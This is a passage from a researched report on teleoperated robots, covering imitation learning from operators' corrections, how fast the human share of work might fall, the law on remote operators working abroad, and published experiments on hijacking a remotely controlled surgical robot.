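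All these policies still needed robot data at the end of training. *EgoScale*, an NVIDIA study (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), started with 20,854 hours of human video. It added 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of recordings of robots, doing similar tasks under matching cameras, then up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each final task. The video and the matched recordings improved the average success rate by 54% over a policy without that earlier training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human video makes robot data more effective but doesn't replace it.

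Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and increased first-person video from about 18 hours to 1,850. Policies became up to 20% more accurate at predicting where the robot's wrist should go, but didn't consistently improve at turning the wrist or placing the fingers, which matter for skilled handwork. In simulated kitchens, two kinds of policy each gained 13 or 14 successes in 240 attempts, and chance could explain either gain. Zheng and colleagues saw large improvements on tasks for the fingers, such as separating playing cards. But they had over ten times as much video, and the clear trend they found was in predicting human hands, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured errors on robots.

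Video will therefore probably supply most of the general knowledge, while teleoperation adapts it to a particular robot and to fine finger movements. If a robot needs one hour of demonstrations per task, as Generalist claims, teaching 1,000 tasks to each of ten different robots would take 10,000 hours, about as much as Physical Intelligence collected for π0. At the Chinese trainer's rate of three and a half usable hours a day, 12 operators could record that in roughly a year. Micro1 already has more than 300 times as many people filming their chores.

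## How operators' corrections train the robot and shrink the human share

A policy trained only on demonstrations can work well for a few seconds and still fail at a task that takes several minutes. Recordings of operators' interventions can teach it how to recover, so people control the robots for less and less of the time.

### Why copying fails on long tasks

As a policy drifts into positions that no operator recorded, each small error makes the next one more likely. Roboticists call this compounding error.

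Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast these errors can grow. Let $T$ be the number of actions in a task, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert gets into. Each action has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a mistake, and $J$ is the expected total cost. For a policy $\pi$ that copies an expert $\pi^*$,

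$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

The policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and up to $T$ actions may go wrong after it. In a task of 100 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, the formula allows up to 10 extra mistakes, and doubling the length of the task raises that to 40. This is a worst case. Many tasks lead to fewer mistakes, but in some the number does grow with the square of the length.

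### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs the robot and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided. In some versions, the expert controls a random fraction of the actions, which shrinks from round to round.
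3. For every situation the robot reached, the expert records what she would have done.
4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier recordings and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

The policy therefore learns from its own mistakes as well as from the expert's good runs. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

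$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the best available policy's average error across the situations from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $O(1)$ doesn't grow with $T$. If $u$ is 2 and the error rate is again 0.1%, a task of 100 actions has 0.2 extra mistakes plus that fixed amount. Doubling the task's length adds only another 0.2.

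The result assumes that the expert is willing to answer for every situation and that her answers are good. Some policy of the chosen type must do well in all the situations gathered, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and this version of the result assumes unlimited recordings in each round. The proof also needs a training error with a single lowest point (strong convexity), which neural networks generally don't have.

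The most important assumption for handling objects is that mistakes are recoverable. An operator can pick up a fallen can, so $u$ is small in that case. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, such as smashing a bottle, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

### Deciding when a person takes over

Step 3 is awkward for a human operator. She has to keep giving commands while the robot does something else, so she can't see what her own commands would have done. If control passes back and forth at random, the robot seems to respond late, and she starts to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the operator decide when to take over. She watches the robot, takes full control when it is heading for trouble, brings it back to safety and then returns control to it. Only her recoveries go into the new training data.

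Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained by plain copying left the road six times and had one collision. The policy trained with DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and the one trained with the new method did neither. The test was short, so these numbers are weak evidence. In the last round of training, the drivers supplied fewer corrections than planned because the policy no longer got into enough situations that needed correcting.

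The method only suits work in which people can quickly spot and react to danger. An operator in Manila sees a bottle tipping later than someone beside the shelf would, so she will sometimes intervene after it has fallen. She also has to watch constantly, so she can oversee very few robots.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests help instead. To judge whether a situation is new, the software runs several policies trained on different samples of the recordings and measures how much their chosen actions differ. To judge risk, it estimates the chance that the robot will finish the task from where it is. The robot calls a person if the difference rises above one threshold or the chance of finishing falls below another. The user sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the software works out the thresholds from situations the robot has already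 met.

In a simulated task, a robot had to put a ring over a peg. After training, the policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the person had decided when to intervene and 24 with plain copying. But people controlled about 42% of the steps in successful training attempts, compared with 17% when they decided when to intervene, so some of the improvement may come from having more human data. Although the budget limits how often people step in, a few long interventions can still take up a lot of their time.

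The saving was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks while also playing a memory game whenever no robot needed help. When they had to watch all three robots and decide when to intervene, they completed 5.1 tasks and had no time for the game.

Hoque and colleagues also taught a surgical robot to thread a cable around four pegs. A policy trained only by copying people failed all 15 times, while one that could request help during training succeeded 12 times. When it could still ask a person for help, the second policy succeeded every time. On this one task, the share of steps that people controlled fell from about a quarter during training to 2% afterwards.

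A large fleet also needs a way to decide which robot gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ranks robots by how urgently they need a person. Stuck robots come first, then those in unfamiliar situations, then those likely to get stuck. Early in training, however, the system leaves stuck robots waiting, because the supervisors' time is better spent teaching a weak policy than repeatedly rescuing it.

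The study measured the return on human effort, roughly the number of successes divided by the time people spent helping. With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, its ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods. However, the supervisors were software, and the simulation let them switch between robots instantly. In a test with two people and four real robot arms that pushed a block around a table, the advantage was small. People often had several equally good ways to push the block, which made the policy uncertain even when it didn't need help.

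### Learning from robots that are already at work

A company with paying customers can't let its robots fail just to learn from the failures. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues designed Sirius for this situation (*Robot Learning on the Job*, 2022). An operator makes sure each task succeeds, and engineers use recordings of the tasks to train the policy for the next round.

These recordings vary in quality. A correction shows how to escape a problem, but the robot's movements just before it probably caused the problem. Sirius therefore gives each recorded action $a$ in situation $s$ a weight $w$, and looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that maximise

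$$\sum_{(s,a)} w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Training gives operators' corrections a high weight and the movements just before them a low weight. Without the weights, thousands of routine successes could outweigh a few useful corrections, and the policy might learn to repeat the movements that made people intervene. Liu and colleagues report a success rate on real robots 27% higher than that of the best earlier methods. The policy did at least as well when they cut the memory used for recordings to 15% of the full amount, so storing every hour of routine work may be unnecessary.

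A later system, *ARMADA* (2025), detects failures itself and lets people share several robots. After two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA had more room to improve because it started with more interventions, a result of moving the robot back to an earlier position before a person takes over.

### Adding trial and error

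A policy that copies teleoperators' corrections will be slow, because teleoperators often take several times as long as people working by hand. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the robot practise and rewarding it for success. On its own, this can take a very long time, because a robot that moves at random will hardly ever assemble anything. Human corrections help by showing the robot which movements to try.

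*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that made this combination work on real robots. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while a person watches and sometimes takes over with a 3D mouse. A separate program judges from the camera images whether each attempt succeeded.

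Tasks included installing parts on a computer motherboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Almost all the policies became nearly perfect after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Compared with imitation learning from the same amount of human data, success rates were twice as high on average and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast. An operator in Manila would earn less than $4 for 2.5 hours, so her wages would be a small part of the cost. But each policy learned only one task in one prepared workspace.

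In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a large general-purpose policy. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an operator ready to take over, and people record whether it succeeded. A second network learns to predict, from any moment in the task, how much longer it will take. If one second of movement cuts the predicted time remaining by two seconds, that movement was better than expected.

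The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with a label that marks each movement as better or worse than expected. Corrections always get the "better" label. When the robot goes to work, engineers set the label to "better", so it produces the kind of movement that saved time in the recordings. Nobody has to demonstrate those faster movements, because the robot finds them during practice.

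The table lists the human help and the results. The 720 supervised attempts with boxes would have taken at most 120 hours if none ran past the ten-minute limit used in testing.

| System and task | Human help | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, assembly and other tasks | 20–30 demonstrations; corrections during 1–2.5 hours of training | Nearly perfect on almost all tasks | 1.8 times as fast as imitation learning |
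| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | Demonstrations; no corrections in two rounds of 300 attempts | Over 90% | 50% more items an hour |
| RECAP, cardboard boxes | Demonstrations; 720 supervised attempts and 1,200 without an operator | About 90% for folding and labelling | Twice as many boxes an hour |
| RECAP, a T-shirt that must end collar up | Demonstrations; no corrections in two rounds of 600 attempts | 97% | – |

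RECAP also roughly halved failures in making espresso and folding varied laundry. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. The company ran these tests itself. Even at a 90% success rate, an operator would still have to deal with one failed attempt in ten.

Amin and colleagues think corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts don't correct it consistently, and operators can't easily make the robot faster. Operators are most useful for correcting large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. The T-shirt results suggest that the robot can then learn much of the rest through practice. Even attempts without corrections used human labour, though, because people had to judge each one and put things back for the next.

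Newer research tries to get more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations per task and uses the actions people chose as the basis for training the software that scores the robot's actions. Its five tests on a real arm include precise assembly and handling soft objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier methods for using trial and error to learn a whole task instead of treating its stages separately, and for not explicitly preparing the robot for changes in what its cameras see. That preparation matters to a company that keeps opening new sites.

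### How quickly the human share might fall

A simple model assumes that the human share falls as a power of the fleet's accumulated working time. If $h$ is the human share after $R$ robot-hours, and $h_0$ was the share after $R_0$ robot-hours, then

$$h(R) = h_0\left(\frac{R}{R_0}\right)^{-b}.$$

The exponent $b$ measures how fast the robots improve. This is an assumption borrowed from learning curves in other work, and the experiments above have too few rounds to test it.

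Suppose 300 robots each work eight hours a day, and after a year the fleet has worked 876,000 hours and people control the robots 5% of the time. The human share would fall to 0.5% after ten times as many hours if the exponent is 1, or a hundred times as many if it is 0.5. The table shows how much longer that takes with different fleets.

| Fleet after the first year | Time to reach 0.5% if $b=1$ | Time to reach 0.5% if $b=0.5$ |
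|---|---|---|
| Stays at 300 robots | 9 years | 99 years |
| Doubles at the start of every year | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| Jumps to 16,000 robots | 2 months | 22 months |

A big fleet has a huge advantage if all its robots share one policy. Two months is too optimistic, because engineers need time to retrain the policy and check that it hasn't got worse at other tasks. But a company with 16,000 robots could plausibly make as much progress in two years as a small competitor would in decades.

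The exponent may depend on whether robots learn only from corrections. As they improve, each robot-hour produces fewer corrections, so learning slows down. Suppose the human share is inversely proportional to the number of correction hours collected so far, $C$. Then

$$h = \frac{k}{C}, \qquad \frac{dC}{dR} = h = \frac{k}{C}, \qquad \text{so } C \approx \sqrt{2kR} \quad\text{and}\quad h \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{2R}},$$

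where $k$ is a constant. The exponent is 0.5, even though doubling the corrections always halves the human share. Robots that also learn from their own successes and failures, as in RECAP, keep getting useful data when nobody intervenes. They might therefore achieve a higher exponent, though nobody has shown this over years of commercial work.

### Why the fall can stop or reverse

Common failures are the easiest to fix because operators record many examples of them. A failure that happens once in 100,000 robot-hours would occur about nine times a year in the 300-robot fleet. If a policy needed 50 examples to learn the recovery, collecting them would take more than five years. The rare failures that remain may also have little in common, so learning to handle one might not help much with the others.

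New products are a separate source of failures. Suppose 1% of drinks come in bottles the robot hasn't handled before, and it fails on half of them. That adds failures on 0.5% of all drinks, however good the robot has become with familiar bottles. If new shapes keep arriving before the robot learns the previous ones, more robot-hours can't bring the failure rate below 0.5%.

New sites can raise the average share of time that robots need help, even while every existing site improves. If robots in old shops need help 0.5% of the time and robots in new shops need it 5% of the time, a fleet with equal numbers of each averages 2.75%. A company that publishes only the average may therefore seem to have stopped making progress when it is expanding. Still, the average is the figure that matters to an employer deciding how many operators to hire.

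A falling human share can also be misleading. If an engineer makes the robot skip difficult bottles, operators intervene less, but shop staff have to handle those bottles instead. Reports of intervention rates should therefore include a count of finished tasks.

### Evidence from robots at work

NVIDIA put Telexistence's human share at under 2% in 2022, and Rest of World put it at 4% in 2025, but the first figure probably counts drinks and the second working time. If shelving a drink takes 30 seconds and a rescue takes a minute, failing on 2% of drinks means that people are in control 3.9% of the time, so the two figures could differ this much even if the robot hadn't changed.

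Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which retells the Rest of World report, adds that operators intervene about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time. At that rate, one seat staffed around the clock handles 150 interventions a day. With about 18 robots per seat, as the staff numbers suggest, each robot needs help roughly eight times a day. Whether that is an improvement on 2022 depends on how many drinks the average shop sells, which these figures don't include. Eight interventions would be 0.8% of 1,000 drinks a day, a clear improvement, but 2% of 400 drinks, which would be no improvement.

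Either way, the recordings could be valuable to Physical Intelligence, which gets them under an agreement Telexistence announced in June 2025, according to Holistic News. If operators fill about 17 seats and keep up 50 interventions a shift, they would produce over 900,000 recoveries a year. At an average of one minute each, these would total about 15,500 hours, more than the roughly 10,000 hours used to train Physical Intelligence's π0 policy. The recordings would show exactly the situations the robots can't handle, though many would be nearly identical.

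The tests Amin and colleagues published cover laundry, boxes and coffee, so they don't show how much the shop data helps. The newer robots can put fallen bottles back automatically, which could be due to the recordings, better hardware or both.

Self-driving cars have a much longer public record. California requires companies to report how often a test driver has to take over from the software or the software hands control back. These drivers sit in the car rather than operating it remotely, and companies have some discretion over what counts. Waymo's reports, which cover years ending in November, give the following numbers.

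| Year | Miles driven in California | Takeovers | Takeovers per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (first report, 14 months) | 424,000 | 341 | 0.80 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 0.20 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 0.18 |
| 2018 | 1,272,000 | 114 | 0.09 |
| 2019 | 1,454,000 | 110 | 0.08 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 0.03 |
| 2021 | 2,326,000 | 292 | 0.13 |

Between the first report and 2019, the rate fell to about a tenth while Waymo's accumulated miles in California grew about tenfold, which gives an exponent of about 1. This estimate is generous because Waymo was also learning from simulation and millions of miles in other states, and it replaced its sensors during that period.

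In 2021 the rate nearly quadrupled. Waymo was expanding its tests in San Francisco that year with a new generation of cars, and busy streets probably explain much of the increase. A model fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted this. A restocking company that moved from small shops to supermarkets could see a similar unpredicted increase, even after several years of good figures.

### Fewer hours per robot, but perhaps more jobs

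A fleet can need more operators even as the human share falls, if it grows fast enough. At a human share of 5%, 300 robots working eight hours a day need 120 hours of help a day. At 0.5%, 16,000 robots working the same hours need 640, more than five times as much. The number of jobs would grow more slowly than that, because operators in a larger control centre spend less time waiting for requests.

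The total hours of help from operators depend on both the exponent and how fast the fleet grows. If the number of robots and their accumulated hours both double every year, an exponent of 0.5 cuts the human share by 29% a year, but the total hours of help still rise by 41%. With an exponent of 1, the human share halves each year and the total stays the same.

Once each of FamilyMart's 16,000 or so shops has a robot, the fleet will stop growing, and further improvements will reduce the work for operators unless they can move to another chain or another kind of robot. An operator hired early in the expansion might see demand grow for several years before it falls.

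## What the law says when the operator is in another country

Governments regulate remote work on roads much more closely than remote work in shops and homes, and few of their rules mention which country the operator is in. An operator in Manila can use a robot to pick up a can in a Tokyo shop without a Japanese visa, work permit or licence. If she drove a car through Tokyo remotely, the police would want to know whether she could drive and how to reach her after a crash.

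When the operator and the machine are in different countries, someone has to decide who counts as the driver, which country's licence that person needs and who pays after an accident. Someone also has to inspect the control room, but inspectors normally have no powers outside their own country.

Employment law is the simplest part, because the law of the place where a person works usually applies. Manila operators get at least 10% extra pay for night work under Philippine law, rather than the 25% they would get under Japanese law. Japanese law still requires the Tokyo shop to protect its own staff from the robot, wherever the operator is.

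### Driving and giving advice

Whether a remote operator counts as a driver depends mainly on what she can make the vehicle do. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the United States, says its remote staff can advise a lorry but can't steer, brake or accelerate it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla's remote staff normally give advice too, but as a last resort they can drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 miles an hour.

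The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told a Senate hearing that "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers," according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. On that view, a company would be responsible for its cars' mistakes whether its staff were in Texas or Manila.

### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

At the same hearing, on 4 February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, about remote operators, and Peña said that some of them work overseas. Markey had written to Waymo and six other companies the day before. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, gave the details in a letter dated 17 February.

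Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, working in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. Half of all its assistants are in the Philippines, where contractors oversee them under Waymo's supervision. The assistants there need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars operate and retrains all its assistants every six months.

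When a car requests help, a remote assistant might check whether a passenger has left a mess, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggested path. A senior team based only in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. That team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had done so only in training.

McNamara's argument that the assistants don't drive depends on these limits. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and agreed that it met an industry consortium's definition of remote assistance.

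But advice can still determine what a car does. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car wrong information. The assistant didn't operate the controls, and the car could have rejected the advice. A law that regulates only people who steer would not cover this kind of mistake.

### Markey's report and his proposed rules

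Senator Edward J. Markey's office published the companies' answers on 31 March 2026 in a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo was the only one of the seven with operators abroad, and the only one where a large share of its operators had no US driving licence. The companies also reported very different delays.

| Company and operators' location | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
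| May Mobility, US | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro, US | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Motional, US | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox, US | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla, US | – | – |

McNamara argued that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network. The extra 100 milliseconds for Waymo's assistants in the Philippines is about what a cable across the Pacific adds, so distance clearly affects Waymo's delay. However, the video delay to Motional's operators inside the United States is longer than Waymo's typical delay to the Philippines, so requiring operators to be in the country wouldn't guarantee a short delay.

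Markey's office warns that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An assistant typically takes seconds to answer, so a delay of a tenth of a second should rarely matter. The school bus case is also weak evidence against hiring abroad, because the report leaves open whether that assistant had a US licence or saw outdated video.

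Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate. He also promised a bill that would set standards for delay and for operators' location and qualifications, and require companies to report on their remote operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The announcement included no maximum delay and left unclear whether the location rule would cover assistants as well as drivers. He doesn't appear to have introduced the bill as of December 2026.

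### California's narrower law

In February, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office. California has since passed a similar rule, but it applies only to remote operators who drive.

The Californian bill was originally much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the version of 24 March, which covered assistants as well as remote drivers. That version would have required all of them to be in the United States and hold a Californian licence. It would also have required robotaxi companies to have at least one remote worker for every three cars. Waymo has about one for every 43, so it would have needed about 14 times as many for the same number of cars.

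The Reason Foundation objected to treating assistants like drivers in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, and called the Californian licence requirement an arbitrary geographic restriction. Lawmakers removed the staffing ratio and the rules on assistants' location and licences from the bill. The amendments seem to have met at least some of the industry's concerns, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

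Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text, although the summary above it still describes the earlier version. From July 2028, a remote driver must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The law defines a remote driver as someone who performs at least part of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. Someone who gives a car information, advice or a new goal is a remote assistant and can work from anywhere. Waymo can therefore keep its assistants in the Philippines as long as they don't drive.

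The law's opening findings still state that people who provide "remote input" must be in the United States. Findings can help a court interpret an unclear law, but they don't create a duty. The location rule clearly covers only drivers. The new civil penalties don't apply to that rule, so California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the companies' permits, would probably have to enforce it.

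The law also regulates the quality of the help directly, by requiring companies to have enough network capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once and enough staff to respond immediately. These rules address a problem from San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, when some emergency workers spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the union that sponsored the bill.

Federal law could still override California's. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, contained a clause that would displace state rules on self-driving vehicles. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes another bill that would create the first federal framework for driverless lorries. The national strategy that the Department of Transportation published in September created no binding duties. A Commerce Department rule restricts vehicle software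 and hardware linked to China or Russia, but it concerns who supplies the technology, so it does not stop a Philippine assistant using American software from helping an American car.

### Remote driving in other countries

International road law doesn't settle whether a remote driver may be in another country. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver but doesn't specify where the driver must be. An amendment in force since 2022 lets an automated system meet this requirement if it follows the rules of the country where it is used. Countries have discussed remote driving at the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, but they still set their own rules.

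In *Remote Driving* (2023), Britain's Law Commission advised the government to prohibit people abroad from remotely driving vehicles in Britain until international agreements made enforcement possible. British police can't easily arrest a driver in another country or test them for alcohol after a crash. The Commission also advised that remote drivers shouldn't be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection, and that victims should receive compensation without having to prove fault.

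The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 didn't include the ban. It created a licensing system for companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board, which the government aims to have fully working in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle doesn't count as travelling autonomously if a person is watching it so they can intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore can't use a self-driving authorisation to cover cars that somebody abroad is driving.

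Germany permits remote driving under supervision. Its regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial and treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver. Companies need official approval for their vehicles and the areas where they operate. A control room that German officials couldn't inspect would be hard to fit into this system.

Japan has permitted driverless vehicle services since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the local public safety commission, which oversees the police, and must appoint a supervisor who is in the vehicle or watches it remotely. Its operating plan states where it manages the service from. Lighter rules apply to small delivery robots that travel on pavements. Neither set of rules applies to a robot arm behind a shop's drinks shelves, so Telexistence can use operators in Manila.

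China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis, the same ratio that California considered. Chinese data law makes it hard to put those officers abroad, because companies must store important vehicle data in China and pass a security assessment before exporting it. Video of streets can include such data.

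| Place | Where the operator can be |
|---|---|
| Florida | In the United States |
| California, from July 2028 | Remote drivers in the United States; assistants anywhere |
| Britain | The Law Commission advised against driving from abroad; the 2024 Act has no such ban |
| Germany | Somewhere that meets the German approval conditions |
| Japan | For driverless services, at a site named in the operating plan or in the vehicle |
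| China | In practice, usually in China because of data rules |

### Shops, factories and homes

Away from roads, most law concerns the machine, the workplace or the data. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to build machines that stay safe if their connection fails, and to protect the controls against tampering. A supervisor must also be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. The regulation doesn't require that supervisor to be in the EU.

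The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, including many robots. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act should make it harder for an outsider to take over a robot, but it can't stop an operator from misusing access that her employer gave her.

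Data protection law matters most in homes. If a European customer buys a humanoid like 1X's NEO, the pictures it takes of her kitchen are personal data when they can identify her or her visitors. The company needs a legal basis for letting an operator see them, and another if it keeps them to train a control policy. The owner's consent doesn't automatically cover a guest.

Under EU data law, letting a separate company in Manila watch live video from a European home counts as sending personal data to the Philippines, even if nobody there stores it. The EU hasn't recognised Philippine privacy law as equivalent to its own, so the robot company would normally use standard contract terms and check that Philippine law doesn't undermine them. Those terms have to provide much of the protection because Philippine privacy law largely exempts data lawfully collected from residents of other countries.

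American law is less uniform. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, which matters if the robot has a microphone. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, limits access by people in China, Russia and four other countries to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. A home robot company would have to consider this rule if its operators were in Shenzhen, but usually not if they were in Manila.

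### Licences for remote surgeons

Medicine already has licensing rules for remote work. An American doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, so a surgeon in Florida may need a Georgia licence to operate remotely on a patient there. For telemedicine between EU member states, the doctor instead needs a licence in their own country, because EU law treats the care as taking place there.

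Remote surgery between continents still depends on the patient's country and hospital accepting the surgeon. Having a locally licensed surgeon in the room makes this easier, because that surgeon can take over and answer for the patient's care. Most employers of robot operators couldn't afford to keep a second qualified person beside the robot.

### An injury involving three countries

Suppose an operator in Manila controls a Japanese-made restocking arm in a Hamburg shop. A customer reaches into the shelf as the arm moves, and it breaks her wrist. She claims $20,000.

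German law would normally apply, because EU rules use the law of the country where the injury happened. The customer could claim against the operator, but $20,000 is more than five years' pay even at the top of the Manila range. The customer could also claim against the operator's employer, although German law lets an employer escape some such claims by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If the customer won in Hamburg and the Manila company refused to pay, she would have to ask a Philippine court to recognise the judgment.

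She probably has a better claim against the shop. A German shop owes its customers a duty of care and may be responsible for the mistakes of people it uses to meet that duty, including contractors. The shop is also easy to find and likely to be insured.

The robot's maker might be liable too, for example if the arm lacked a sensor to stop it near a hand, or if its software accepted a command based on old video. Under new EU rules for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and the customer has to prove that the arm was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless. Because the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim against the company that imported the arm.

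The recordings could then show whether the operator saw the hand, how delayed the picture was and whether the arm tried to stop. A shop that lets a contractor keep the only copy in Manila may struggle to defend itself or recover its money. The shop and contractor would be wise to agree in advance who stores the recordings, who insures the work and who pays for a lost connection.

A prosecutor would have more trouble than the customer. If the injury were fatal and the operator had been drunk, German police would need Philippine help to question her, and perhaps to bring her to trial. By the time that help came, it would be too late for a useful alcohol test.

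### The case for and against location rules

Inspection and prosecution are the best reasons to require operators to be in the same country as the robot. A labour inspector can visit a domestic control room without warning, and the police can question an operator the same day. Such access matters most for operators who drive at speed, because they can kill people and the best evidence may disappear within hours.

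Security is a weaker reason, though still a serious one. A foreign government may be able to demand access to a control room, and Markey's office points out that American data protection rules may not apply there. The risk depends on the country and on what the operators can do. Operators who can only answer queries from cars are less dangerous than those who can steer them. Domestic staff can also misuse their access or lose their passwords.

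Delay is a poor reason to restrict where operators work, because governments can limit delay directly. A rule could require companies to measure the delay in every session and stop remote driving when it gets too long. That would rule out a slow connection within the United States but allow a fast one from a neighbouring country.

Regulators could also test competence directly, by making every remote operator pass an exam on the road rules of the places where their vehicles drive. Markey is right that a Philippine licence doesn't show that someone knows American road law, and a Michigan licence doesn't show that its holder knows California's rules either.

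Some people support location rules because they want to protect jobs. A union sponsored the California bill, and the bill's findings mention transport workers who lose their jobs. Protecting those workers is a legitimate aim, but a location rule helps few of them if a company needs only one assistant for every 43 cars.

Governments could also license control rooms abroad, on condition that inspectors can visit without warning and that a company with money in the country where the robots work accepts liability. The US Federal Aviation Administration already does something similar with aircraft repair workshops in other countries, which it certifies and inspects. Licensing would be expensive for a company with ten operators but manageable for Waymo. It would suit remote assistance and slow robots on private premises, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the drunk driver. Until countries agree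 on how to investigate and prosecute remote drivers across borders, there is a good case for keeping operators who drive on public roads in the same country as their vehicles.

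## How control of a remote robot can be taken over

A law that requires an operator to be in the same country as her robot can't stop someone in another country from taking over her controls. A robot built for remote control has to accept commands from outside the building, while a factory arm that repeats one programme on a closed network can block them all. Telexistence's restocking arm, for example, has to accept outside commands so that a person in Manila can move it when a can falls.

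The owner of a remote robot relies on several people and systems that she doesn't fully control, and someone could take over the robot through any of them.

| Point of trust | What it does | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's account | Shows who is at the controls | Use every robot the operator may use |
| Control room | Connects staff to many robots | Reach all those robots, or give other people access |
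| Maker's cloud service | Matches users with robots | Reach other customers' robots, perhaps a whole fleet |
| Network link | Carries video and commands | Delay or block them, or change them if they are unprotected |
| Update system | Installs new software | Replace the software on every robot |
| Local wireless set-up | Gets a new robot online | Take over a robot from nearby |

Many robots that work without a remote operator also have a cloud service, software updates and wireless set-up. Remote operation adds the operator's account, the control room and a link through which someone can move the robot at any moment.

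### Interference with the link

The best-known experiments on this kind of attack used the Raven II, a surgical robot for research. At the University of Washington, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (*To Make a Robot Secure*, 2015) put a computer between the robot and its controls. Students used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard while the computer interfered.

Adding delays made the task take about five times as long on average. In another test, the computer altered the students' commands, sometimes swapping the robot's left and right arms. All five students finished, and most adjusted within a second and a half, but one seems not to have noticed anything wrong. They all knew an attack might come, which a surgeon normally wouldn't know.

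The researchers could also take full control of the robot, because it acted on any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it. They could make it follow their commands and ignore the student's. They found that a single message could trigger its automatic emergency stop, which was meant to protect patients, and that repeating the message kept the robot from restarting. An attacker could have made an operation impossible this way.

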